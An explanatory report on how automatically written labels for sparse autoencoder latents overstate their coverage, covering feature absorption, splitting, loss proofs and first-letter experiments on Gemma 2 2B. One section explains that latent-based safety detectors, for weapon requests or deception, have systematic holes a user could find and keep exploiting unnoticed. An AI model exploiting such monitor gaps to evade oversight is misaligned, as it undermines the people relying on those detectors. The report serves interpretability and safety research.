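# How Automatic Labels for Sparse Autoencoder Latents Overstate What the Latents Detect

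## How a latent gets its label and what it means for the label to cover a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a language model into many separate units, called latents, in the hope that each will correspond to something a person can name. Another language model usually writes a short description of each latent, called a label, based on texts that activate it. These labels let people search an SAE by topic, but they are often broader than what the latent detects. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Latent 6510 activates on most tokens that begin with S, so it looks like a detector for "starts with S". But it doesn't activate on the token "short",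 where a different latent, 1085, activates instead.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the later layers use to predict what comes next. Most of these numbers don't stand for a single thing. The usual theory is that a model has far more concepts to represent than an activation has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition.

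An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation $a$ into a strength for every latent, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

For each latent, the first formula multiplies the activation by the latent's encoder weights, adds a constant, and uses the function $\sigma$ to set the result to zero unless it is high enough. A latent at zero is silent, and any other latent fires with a strength equal to the result. The second formula multiplies each latent's decoder direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results. The encoder weights determine when a latent fires, and the decoder direction determines what it contributes. Absorption, described below, can occur because these do not always match.

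Training minimises a loss with two terms, which *Follow the Features* (2026) writes in the standard way:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of all the latents that fire, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and cap the number of latents that may fire. Both approaches make the SAE sparse. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents that fire on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The SAE with latent 6510 has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, so about one latent in 280 fires on a typical token.

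This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents. It doesn't reward latents for matching human ideas, so whether they do has to be checked after training. A latent is a unit in the SAE's hidden layer. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "starts with S", whether or not any latent tracks it. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to conclude that a unit that fires on S-words is the model's S concept.

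### How the label gets written

SAEs have too many latents to label by hand. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 latents per SAE. Each SAE covers only one location in one model, and Google DeepMind (2024) released hundreds of them for two Gemma 2 models as Gemma Scope, the collection that includes latent 6510. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts a page (a "dashboard") for each latent, now lets users search 50 million latents and similar vectors.

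A language model, called the explainer, writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study and its SAE and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it fired at least once, put double angle brackets around the firing tokens, and listed the strength of each firing after the snippet. They gave the 40 snippets to the explainer, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, and asked for a concise description of what the marked text had in common. This cost about $200 per million latents. They released the labels with Neuronpedia, where anyone can look up a latent and read what it supposedly detects.

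The explainer is given only snippets in which the latent fired. In an example prompt from EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, the marked words in three snippets are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". "Idioms" is a sensible guess, but the same snippets could come from a latent that fires on all but a few dozen idioms. The unmarked words give a little evidence of where the latent does not fire, but 40 snippets of 32 tokens contain only 1,280 tokens, so any particular exception is unlikely to appear among them. The instructions don't help either, because they allow the explainer to leave out uninformative examples.

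The choice of snippets affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that when an explainer sees only top-activating examples, the snippets where the latent fires most strongly, it writes concise and specific labels that miss much of the latent's weaker activity. When the examples come from the whole range of strengths, the labels fit more of that activity but can become too broad. In both cases, the explainer sees only snippets where the latent fires.

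Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) devised the method at OpenAI, originally to label neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to label the individual neurons of the much older GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises the procedure: the explainer received sequences of tokens with the neuron's activation on each, and wrote a short account of what the neuron fires on. OpenAI's announcement of the same name as the 2023 paper covered all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. The complaint that labels are too broad also dates from the original paper, which credits Leo Gao in its list of contributions with first noticing that explanations were "overly broad".

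Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to SAEs later in 2023. In July 2024 EleutherAI published open code for it, estimating that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. The bracketed snippets come from EleutherAI's version, whereas Bills and colleagues had listed the tokens one per line with a number beside each.

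Until mid-2025, Neuronpedia's main method was still an adaptation of the 2023 one. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, then introduced a replacement that also gives the explainer the tokens that the latent makes the model more likely to output, and requires a very short answer. One latent's old label, a jumble of locations, political words and code, became "cities", and another's went from 23 words to "sounds". Lin says the new method may do worse on subtle patterns that run over longer texts, though he had not found a case. The short labels are much easier to read, and probably more accurate in these two cases, but a one-word label can't include an exception, so "cities", taken literally, covers every city.

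The 2026 literature still largely follows this method. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) calls labelling by language model common practice, and mixes five top-activating snippets with five random ones because the top ones were so alike that they pulled the label towards a surface pattern. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, still describe summarising top-activating examples as a prominent approach. As an alternative, they train a model to produce a label directly from a latent's decoder direction, without snippets. However, its training targets are Neuronpedia labels, which were themselves made from top-activating examples. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use agents that propose rival labels and test them on new prompts, which at least makes it possible to find a silent case. Boggust, Ren and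 colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free text with a structured language, on the grounds that ordinary descriptions are often vague and inconsistent.

Explainer models can label the same latent inconsistently. Latent 14713 at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B has three labels on its Neuronpedia page, each from a different model. One is "words starting with S", another is the letter S at the beginning of words or phrases, and the third is the token "S" followed by punctuation or special characters. These are quite different claims, and a visitor to the page has no obvious way to choose between them.

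Latent 6510's automatic label on Neuronpedia, written by GPT-4o mini, is "references to specific theories or methods in a scientific context", which doesn't mention the letter S. The label "starts with S" comes from Chanin and colleagues, who found the latent by comparing the SAE with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they had trained on the model's activations to recognise first letters. The dashboard supports their reading, since all ten of the output tokens that the latent most promotes begin with S. So in the best-known case of a latent that misses part of what its label describes, the label was carefully chosen by people. The automatic label for the same latent looks simply wrong, rather than too broad.

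### Coverage and precision

To say that a label is too broad, one has to compare two sets of inputs: those that fit the label and those on which the latent fires. Suppose someone checks a latent with the label "starts with S" on 1,000 tokens and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Latent fires | Latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Token starts with S | 80 | 20 |
| Token does not start with S | 5 | 895 |

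Coverage is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the latent fires. Here 100 tokens start with S and the latent fires on 80 of them, so coverage is 80%. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fit the label, which here is 80 out of 85, or 94%. The 20 tokens at the top right are a hole, a set of inputs that fit the label but on which the latent does not fire.

The explainer's snippets all come from the left-hand column. If the latent missed 200 cases of the concept instead of 20, coverage would fall from 80% to 29% while precision stayed at 94%. The 85 firings would be the same, so the explainer would receive the same evidence and could write the same label. An explainer has some chance of noticing low precision, since its sample will include snippets that don't fit the pattern, but it has almost no chance of noticing low coverage.

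Sometimes the dashboard alone shows that coverage must be low. Coverage is at most the share of tokens on which the latent fires divided by the share of tokens that fit the label. Latent 14713 fires on 0.183% of tokens. The dashboard doesn't report how many tokens in its text start with S, but if the figure were 5%, the label "words starting with S" would have a coverage below 4%, even if every firing were on an S-word. The narrower label about "S" before punctuation may well be more accurate.

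Any coverage figure depends on which inputs are counted and what it takes to fit the label. Chanin and colleagues test single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a miss on "short" counts once. In running text, the same miss would count as often as the word appears. Deciding what fits can be awkward even for plain labels, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They take "years between 2000 and 2003" to include 2003, note that usage varies, and replace the label with a finite list of strings that count as fitting it. A different list could give a different coverage for the same latent.

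The names of these two ratios differ between papers, and a reader who misses the difference could reverse a result. Chanin and colleagues treat the latent as a detector of the concept. They take the concept as the truth and the latent's firing as the guess, so the share of S-tokens on which the latent fires is its "recall". Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction about the neuron, with the firing as the truth, so the same ratio is the explanation's "precision". EleutherAI follows this second convention.

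| Name used below | Chanin and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | recall | precision |
| Precision | precision | recall |

In an example from EleutherAI, a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the explainer labels it "the word stop". EleutherAI describes this label as having high recall and low precision, because it accounts for all the firings but also predicts many that never happen. This report instead scores the latent against the label, so here the latent has high precision but low coverage, because the label is too broad. Paulo and colleagues also score the label when they write that labels from top examples have lower "sensitivity", meaning that they fail to account for many of the weaker firings. Such labels are too narrow, and this report counts this as low precision for the latent.

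### Splitting and absorption

Low coverage often has a cause inside the SAE, and the literature describes two such causes. The first is feature splitting, in which several latents divide one concept among themselves. Chanin and colleagues found two latents in a layer-0 SAE of Gemma 2 2B that split "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital L. Because these are tokens and not words, 7112 also fires on the "la" in the middle of *naplaćuje*. The label "starts with L" is too broad for either latent, but it is easy to fix because both latents are simple to find, each has an accurate label available, and together they cover the concept. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this sort of split as much of a problem. Kim and colleagues worry more about what they call incoherent splitting, in which each latent looks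 fine when inspected alone but the boundary between them matches no distinction a person would draw. Two latents might divide the vocabulary of mathematics in this way, for example.

In feature absorption, a general latent is silent on some instances of its concept because a more specific latent, the absorbing latent, supplies the general concept's direction instead. For example, latent 1085 fires on variants of the word "short", and its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. When it fires, it adds that direction to the reconstruction, so latent 6510, the general "starts with S" latent, doesn't need to fire. Training for sparsity favours this arrangement because it penalises two active latents more than one. The language model is unaffected and can still spell the word. But nobody could guess the exception from the general latent's label, and a person searching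 for latents about first letters would have little reason to look at one about the word "short". In partial absorption, the general latent still fires on such cases, but only weakly.

### When silence counts as an answer

Someone browsing an SAE for ideas about what a model represents can tolerate a label that has exceptions, but the exceptions matter more when the latent serves as a detector. Suppose a company finds a latent labeled "requests for help with making a weapon" and blocks any conversation in which it fires. If the latent doesn't fire, the system treats the request as harmless and lets it through. At a coverage of 80%, the system would let through 200 of every 1,000 requests for help with making a weapon.

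The gaps that absorption leaves are also systematic. If another latent has absorbed the requests about one particular weapon, the detector will miss that weapon almost every time, and a user who finds the gap can keep using it. The operator is unlikely to notice, because a missed request leaves no record. False alarms get corrected to some degree because people complain and someone investigates. Adding more latents to the detector would help if the operator knew which ones to add, but the labels of the missing latents give no hint that they belong there. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about detectors for bias and deceptive behaviour, where users need to be confident that a latent tracks all of the behaviour. A label written only from cases where the latent fired cannot give them that confidence.

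## Why training for sparsity leaves exceptions that a label misses

Chanin and colleagues attribute latent 6510's failure to activate on "short" to the sparsity penalty, and they include a short proof that absorption lowers an SAE's training loss. The proof needs only a parent concept, here "starts with S", that can occur alone, and a child concept, here "is the word short", that occurs only with the parent. They call this relationship a hierarchy, and it is common in language. For example, every sonnet is a poem.

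### The proof with two latents

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the directions of the parent and child concepts in activation space. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. (The previous section used $f$ for the strengths of latents, which are $z_1$ and $z_2$ here.) The activation is $f_1$ for an S-word other than "short" and $f_1 + f_2$ for "short".

The SAE has one general latent and one specific latent. Chanin and colleagues give them weights that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

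| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$ each latent detects its own concept and contributes only that concept, which is what people hope an SAE will learn. At $\delta = 1$ the specific latent has fully absorbed the parent's direction.

A latent's strength is the product of its encoder weights and the activation, with negative results set to zero. For an ordinary S-word the general latent fires at 1, the specific latent is silent, and the decoder returns $f_1$, which is correct. For "short" the strengths are

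$$z_1 = (f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = f_2\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{a} = (1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The specific latent supplies exactly the amount of $f_1$ that the general latent leaves out, so reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore doesn't favor a clean general latent over one with a hole. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show more generally that many different sets of weights can bring the reconstruction error to zero, and that some of these recover none of the true concepts.

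That leaves the sparsity penalty to settle the matter. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that an input contains both concepts and $p_{10}$ the probability that it contains the parent alone. The average total strength of the two latents is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, provided that the child ever occurs. Suppose that 25% of inputs contain the parent and that a fifth of those also contain the child, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. Going from no absorption to full absorption lowers the sparsity loss from 0.30 to 0.25. It also lowers the general latent's coverage from 100% to 80%, because the latent is now silent on 5 of every 25 inputs that contain its concept.

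Coverage drops all at once, when $\delta$ reaches 1 and the general latent stops firing on "short". At $\delta = 0.9$ the latent still fires on that word at a tenth of its usual strength, so a strict count of firings would still show full coverage. The loss keeps falling until $\delta = 1$, so nothing in this setup would make training stop before then.

### How far the proof holds

One step in the proof overstates the advantage of absorption. At $\delta = 1$ the specific latent's decoder direction is $f_1 + f_2$, which has a length of about 1.41, so this latent contributes more to the reconstruction per unit of strength than the others do. An SAE with no limit on decoder length could shrink the penalty toward zero by repeatedly halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Two standard ways to prevent this are to fix every decoder direction at length 1 and to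 multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that both lead to the same best solutions, up to scaling.

With either precaution, the total cost of an input that contains both concepts becomes

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This is 2 without absorption and about 1.41 with full absorption, instead of the 1 in the original proof. It falls the whole way between them, so absorption still wins, though it saves only about 0.59 per co-occurrence. With the same probabilities as before:

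| $\delta$ | General latent's strength on "short" | Sparsity loss in the proof | Sparsity loss with decoder length 1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 80% |

Chanin and colleagues also state that their conclusion depends on comparing only SAEs with this family of weights. For inputs made only of these two concepts, a geometric argument shows that no other weights can do better. If every decoder direction has length 1, the total strength needed to rebuild an activation perfectly is at least the activation's length, because a path made of steps can't be shorter than the straight line. The lengths here are 1 for $f_1$ and about 1.41 for $f_1 + f_2$, and full absorption uses exactly those amounts. Dorrell describes how, as an SAE gets very wide, this leads to finer and finer categories until each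 direction in the data has its own latent.

The argument does not require the concepts to be at right angles. Dorrell derives conditions that the best solutions must meet without assuming anything about how the data arose, and one of them is that no latent turns on only while another is active. A clean "short" latent next to a clean "starts with S" latent breaks that condition. If the two decoder directions overlap, with an angle $\theta$ between them, we can add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the general direction to the specific latent's decoder and turn the general latent down to compensate. This is always possible because the general latent is on whenever the specific one is. For each unit of the specific latent's strength, the change lowers the sparsity penalty by $\varepsilon$ and raises it by $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, because the specific latent's decoder is now longer. The net effect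 is a lower penalty unless the two directions are identical.

Dorrell's analysis is also idealised, because it lets the strengths take whatever values minimise the loss, whereas a real encoder has to compute them with one multiplication and a cutoff. Even so, the real SAEs Dorrell checked met the conditions on their own training data and failed them increasingly on data less like it.

Strict hierarchy is a more important assumption. Suppose the child is "surgery" and the parent is "hospitals". Some texts mention surgery but no hospital, and an absorbing latent would add some of the hospital direction to them, causing a reconstruction error of $\delta^2$ in each. The sparsity penalty falls in proportion to $\delta$, while this error is tiny when $\delta$ is small and then grows faster. A little absorption therefore still lowers the training loss, but full absorption may not.

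The penalty in the proof adds up the latents' strengths, as in the loss given earlier, but the Gemma Scope SAEs, including the one with latent 6510, use a design called JumpReLU, whose penalty counts the latents that fire. "Short" uses two latents at any $\delta$ below 1 and one at $\delta = 1$. Full absorption therefore still lowers the count by one, but partial absorption doesn't lower it at all, so the loss doesn't fall steadily towards the exception as it does in the proof. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also analyse a counting penalty, but they use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one shared parent direction replaces the directions of its children, so their formula for when it occurs doesn't apply here.

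Finally, the SAE needs a spare latent for the child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when it doesn't have one. When they gave a toy SAE a single latent for a parent and a child, the latent blended the two, with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent in both encoder and decoder. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the reconstruction error causes the blending. This blending, which they call hedging, gets worse as the SAE gets narrower, whereas absorption gets worse as it gets wider. Shrinking an SAE to remove holes therefore produces blended latents instead.

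None of this proves that training a real SAE ends in absorption, because training doesn't always reach the best solution. However, Tang and colleagues state a theorem that hierarchical concepts also produce absorption at partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. Training can get stuck at such a point even when a better solution exists.

### Absorption in toy experiments

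Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial activations, so they knew which concepts the latents should recover. They used four concepts, each a random direction in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the others and with a strength of exactly 1. One concept appeared in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents, one for each concept, on 100 million activations. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

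They then made a single change, so that one of the rarer concepts (the child) appeared only when the common one (the parent) did, though still in 5% of all inputs. These are the same probabilities as in the worked example above. This time the SAE learned the absorbed solution. The general latent's decoder direction matched the parent perfectly, but the latent fired only when the parent was present and the child was absent. The child latent's decoder direction combined both concepts. The latents for the two unrelated concepts still each detected only their own concept.

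The concepts and their frequencies were the same in both runs, so the hierarchy must have caused the different results. In the independent run, the two concepts appeared together in about 1.25% of inputs, but the rarer one appeared alone three times as often, and absorption would have caused an error in each of those inputs.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same pattern in a separate toy model with a tree of concepts. A standard SAE's parent latent did not fire when the latents for its children did. The paper's alternative, the Matryoshka SAE, must reconstruct the input using only the first few latents, then using a larger group, and so on. A general latent in the first group therefore can't leave gaps for more specific latents to fill, and in this experiment the parent latents fired whichever child was present. This is good evidence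 for the explanation, because the gaps disappear when specific latents can no longer fill them. However, the small inner groups work like very narrow SAEs, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that hedging is worse in them.

Another remedy is to force the general latent's encoder weights to match its decoder direction, since absorption makes them differ ($f_1 - f_2$ versus $f_1$ in the table of weights). This "tying" appeared to solve the problem in early toy models. However, *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to have absorption or something like it. In toy models, tying failed when the SAE had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably normal for a language model.

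Concepts in a real model presumably don't always have a strength of exactly 1. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the general latent no longer switched off cleanly. They list these samples:

| Parent's strength in the input | Child's strength in the input | General latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
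| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In this case, called partial absorption, the absorbing latent always adds the two concepts in the same ratio, so it can't follow changes in the parent's strength, and the general latent has to make up the difference. If the decoder directions have length 1, a strength of 1.27 on the absorbing latent adds 1.00 of the child and about 0.78 of the parent. The general latent then has to add 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75 it has nothing left to add and doesn't fire. The corrected version of the proof gives the same values for $\delta \approx 0.78$, so the formula closely describes what this SAE learned. Because of partial absorption, a general latent may fire weakly on a word in one text and not at all on the same word in another.

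Absorption was only partial with a looser hierarchy, in which the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general latent still fired on inputs that contained both, but more weakly than it should have, at 0.67 (a $\delta$ of about 0.32). However, in an earlier version of this experiment with the same 95% co-occurrence, quadrupling the sparsity penalty stopped the general latent from firing on such inputs, so full absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

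The last variant, a batch TopK SAE, had no sparsity penalty. This type of SAE keeps only the strongest firings in each batch of inputs, with an average of $k$ per input. Chanin and colleagues used 12 concepts. The parent appeared in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of all inputs. They give $k$ as 2 in the text and 12 in a figure caption, but 12 would hardly limit anything. A limit of 2 encourages absorption because an average input contains 2.14 concepts, and full absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90. The SAE's weights showed a very clear absorption pattern. If the absorption was complete, the general latent fired on only 40% of the inputs that contained its concept. This kind of cutoff can also silence a latent just because others fire more strongly, which is a different problem.

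We can't tell from experiments this small how common absorption is in language models. But Chanin and colleagues then found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

### Why the examples don't reveal the exception

A fully absorbed latent fires when the parent feature is present and the child feature is absent. Ignoring any other exceptions, latent 6510 fires on words that start with S, except *short*. But an explainer works from examples in which the latent fired, and these all show the parent without the child. The labels "starts with S" and "starts with S, except *short*" therefore fit the examples equally well. A more capable explainer would have the same evidence, so it would have no reason to choose the longer label. It might predict that the latent has an exception, since SAE latents often do, but it couldn't tell which word the exception is.

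More examples wouldn't help much. If "short" made up 1% of the S-words in a body of text (an invented figure), a random sample of 40 examples from a latent that fires on every S-word would still lack "short" about 67% of the time. Its absence is therefore very weak evidence that the latent misses it. An unmarked "short" elsewhere in the snippets would be better evidence, but the explainer will rarely see one, and would then have to treat that single word as an exception rather than noise.

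A large hole can be easier to notice. If the missing child made up 20% of the parent's cases, as in the toy experiment, 40 random examples from a latent without a hole would all lack that child only about once in 7,500 tries. *Feature Hedging* describes a hypothetical latent for cities in the USA that doesn't fire on New York or Detroit. A careful reader of 40 examples might well wonder why New York was missing, but probably wouldn't notice the absence of Detroit. To draw any conclusion, the reader would need to know how often each city should appear, and the explainer is usually asked only what the examples have in common.

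Partial absorption is hidden in much the same way. In the toy experiment, the general latent fired at 1.00 on the parent alone and at 0.22 or less in the listed cases with the child. If someone ranks the examples by strength and keeps the top 40, all 40 will be parent-only cases. Sampling from the whole range of strengths, as Paulo and colleagues also tried, would include some of the weak firings. But a weak firing on "short" still seems to confirm the label, because "short" is an S-word. The explainer would have to compare the listed strengths to find that one word always scores low. Anyone who uses the latent as a detector and ignores firings below 0.5 will miss these cases, just as if the latent had not fired.

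The proof suggests that labelling a latent by its effect on the model's output, as Lin's newer method for Neuronpedia does in part, would make the problem worse. The exception is in the general latent's encoder weights, which contain $-\delta f_2$, but its decoder direction is simply $f_1$, so the output tokens it promotes should be those of the complete concept. The ten tokens that latent 6510 promotes most all begin with S, as one would expect from a perfect detector. *SAEVerbalizer*, which produces labels from decoder directions without any snippets, has the same weakness in principle.

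Chanin and colleagues note that most work on SAE interpretability relies on top-activating examples, and that some of the more rigorous studies measure only precision, which absorption doesn't lower.

### Splitting is easier to see

Feature splitting also leaves a latent with low coverage of the broad concept, but the examples usually show why. For the two latents that divide "starts with L", an explainer can see that the firing tokens have a capital L in one set and a lowercase l in the other. The examples for latent 7657 include "LIFT" and the name "Louise", and those for latent 7112 include the "li" in "Søli" and in an HTML tag. If a latent fired on both cases and they were equally common, the chance of drawing 40 capitals in a row would be about one in a trillion. An explainer that still wrote "starts with L" would be making a mistake that a better explainer or prompt could fix.

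Unlike absorption, which only removes some of a latent's examples, a split gives each latent's examples something extra in common. Dorrell cites another well-known split, in which a small SAE has one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A larger SAE has separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64 and base64 that encodes ordinary text. An explainer could find each latent's narrower rule in its examples. Dorrell argues that the sparsity objective inevitably splits hierarchies like this one, so the lack of a general base64 latent in the larger SAE doesn't mean that the language model has no general concept of base64.

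This works only when the split follows a distinction that people have words for. In the incoherent splits that Kim and colleagues describe, a latent's examples share nothing that an explainer could name beyond the broad concept, so the label will probably be too broad again. A latent can also have both faults. If latent 7657 did not activate on "London", its examples would still lead an explainer to the capital L but would not show that "London" is an exception.

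## First-letter latents checked against known answers

The toy experiments worked because Chanin and colleagues had built the data and knew which concepts it contained. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, but spelling allows a similar check. A short program can identify the first letter of every token in the vocabulary, so researchers can measure coverage by counting, without debating which tokens fit the label.

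Spelling also provides many hierarchies, since every word that begins with S is a possible child of "starts with S". A language model has to learn spelling because it receives each token as a single unit, not as a row of letters. When Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B ten solved examples and a new token, the model was good at naming the first letter, whatever the token's length, but it got worse at spelling out whole tokens as they got longer.

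### How the test works

Chanin and colleagues used tokens that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt has a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. They recorded the activation at the word "dog", before the model has to answer.

They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of these activations and tested it on the other 20%. A probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and checks whether the sum is high enough, as a latent's encoder does. So if the probe gets a token right, the activation contained the first letter in a form that a latent could have used, and missing information can't explain why a latent missed that token. Unlike the SAE, though, the probe was trained on the right answers, which gives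 it an advantage.

They then ran the activations through the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at every layer and a range of L0 values. In each SAE, they chose one latent as the detector for each letter by finding the latent whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity with that letter's probe. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, scored far above the rest. They got nearly identical results when they instead trained a classifier on the SAE's latents and kept the single most useful one, so the misses below probably don't come from picking the wrong latent.

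### Sparser SAEs have cleaner latents with more holes

Chanin and colleagues score each latent by F1, which combines precision and coverage into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

None of the SAEs matched the probes. The best average scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Letter latents in SAEs with a higher L0 tended to have lower precision and higher coverage.

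The explainer writes its label using only snippets on which the latent fires. In a very sparse SAE, nearly every snippet for an S latent will show an S-word, so "starts with S" will seem an excellent label. But S latents miss the most S-words in these very sparse SAEs.

No single L0 seems to give good results for every letter. Rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs, while others did best at an L0 of around 30 to 50. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal setting from the averages.

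### The word "short"

Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent from the opening example, has an F1 of 0.81, which leaves its coverage quite uncertain. With that score, it could fire on as few as 68% of S-words, if all its firings were on S-words, or on every S-word, if only 68% of its firings were on S-words. The score also doesn't identify which S-words, if any, the latent misses.

Chanin and colleagues looked for an example of absorption in a prompt with several S-words. Latent 6510 fires on all of them except "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. This pattern alone doesn't show absorption, which also requires that latent 1085 supply the "starts with S" direction and that the model use it.

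Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", presumably compared with latent 6510's usual strength on other S-words, since latent 6510 does not fire on "short". A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its strength multiplied by its cosine similarity with the probe, so the two latents contribute about the same amount. The reconstruction of "short" therefore contains roughly as much "starts with S" as the reconstruction of any other S-word.

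The cosine similarity of 0.12 is much smaller than the 0.71 between a fully absorbing latent and the parent concept in the toy model. The toy child concept was a single direction, whereas a latent for a real word probably has to represent the word's meaning, grammar and much else. A similarity of 0.12 is still unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. But the S direction accounts for only about 1.4% (0.12²) of the squared length of latent 1085's decoder direction, so someone browsing latents would have no reason to suspect that this one had anything to do with first letters.

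Next, they tested whether the model's answer depends on latent 1085. They measured the model's confidence in the right letter as

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g[l]$ is the score (the "logit") that the model gives to letter $l$ as the next token and $y$ is the correct letter. They inserted the SAE into the model, added back its reconstruction error so that the output would stay the same, set one latent to zero, and recorded how far $m$ fell. This is called ablation. Zeroing latent 1085 at "short" lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect anywhere near 0.5. Since logits are on a logarithmic scale, a drop of 6 makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong letter.

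So the model relies on latent 1085 to answer S. But this ablation removes everything the latent contributes, and the model might need some other part of that contribution, such as the identity of the word, to work out the spelling. Chanin and colleagues tested this by removing the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeating the ablation. The decoder direction kept about 98.6% of its squared length, but zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the small part along the probe direction must have caused the original drop.

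This is strong evidence about one word in one SAE. The ablations show that the SAE arranged its latents this way, and the training argument explains why an SAE would do so.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to switch the model's answer to a random other letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and turning on the other letter's latent at its average strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the switch was substantial on average, so these latents do influence spelling. But the answer switched completely for some tokens and didn't change at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because zeroing an inactive latent does nothing and the absorbing latent would still supply the true letter. However, the experiment doesn't establish that absorption is the cause.

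### Telling a split from a hole

One has to decide which latents count as detectors for the concept before counting holes. Latents 7112 (lowercase l) and 7657 (capital L) would each appear to have a very large hole if tested alone against "starts with L".

Chanin and colleagues detect splits with k-sparse probing. They pick the $k$ latents most useful for recognising a letter, train a classifier on only those latents, and increase $k$ one at a time. For L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, F1 hardly changed. They treat any rise of more than 0.03 as a sign that the extra latent belongs to a split, and they note that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. By this measure, splits become more common as SAEs get sparser.

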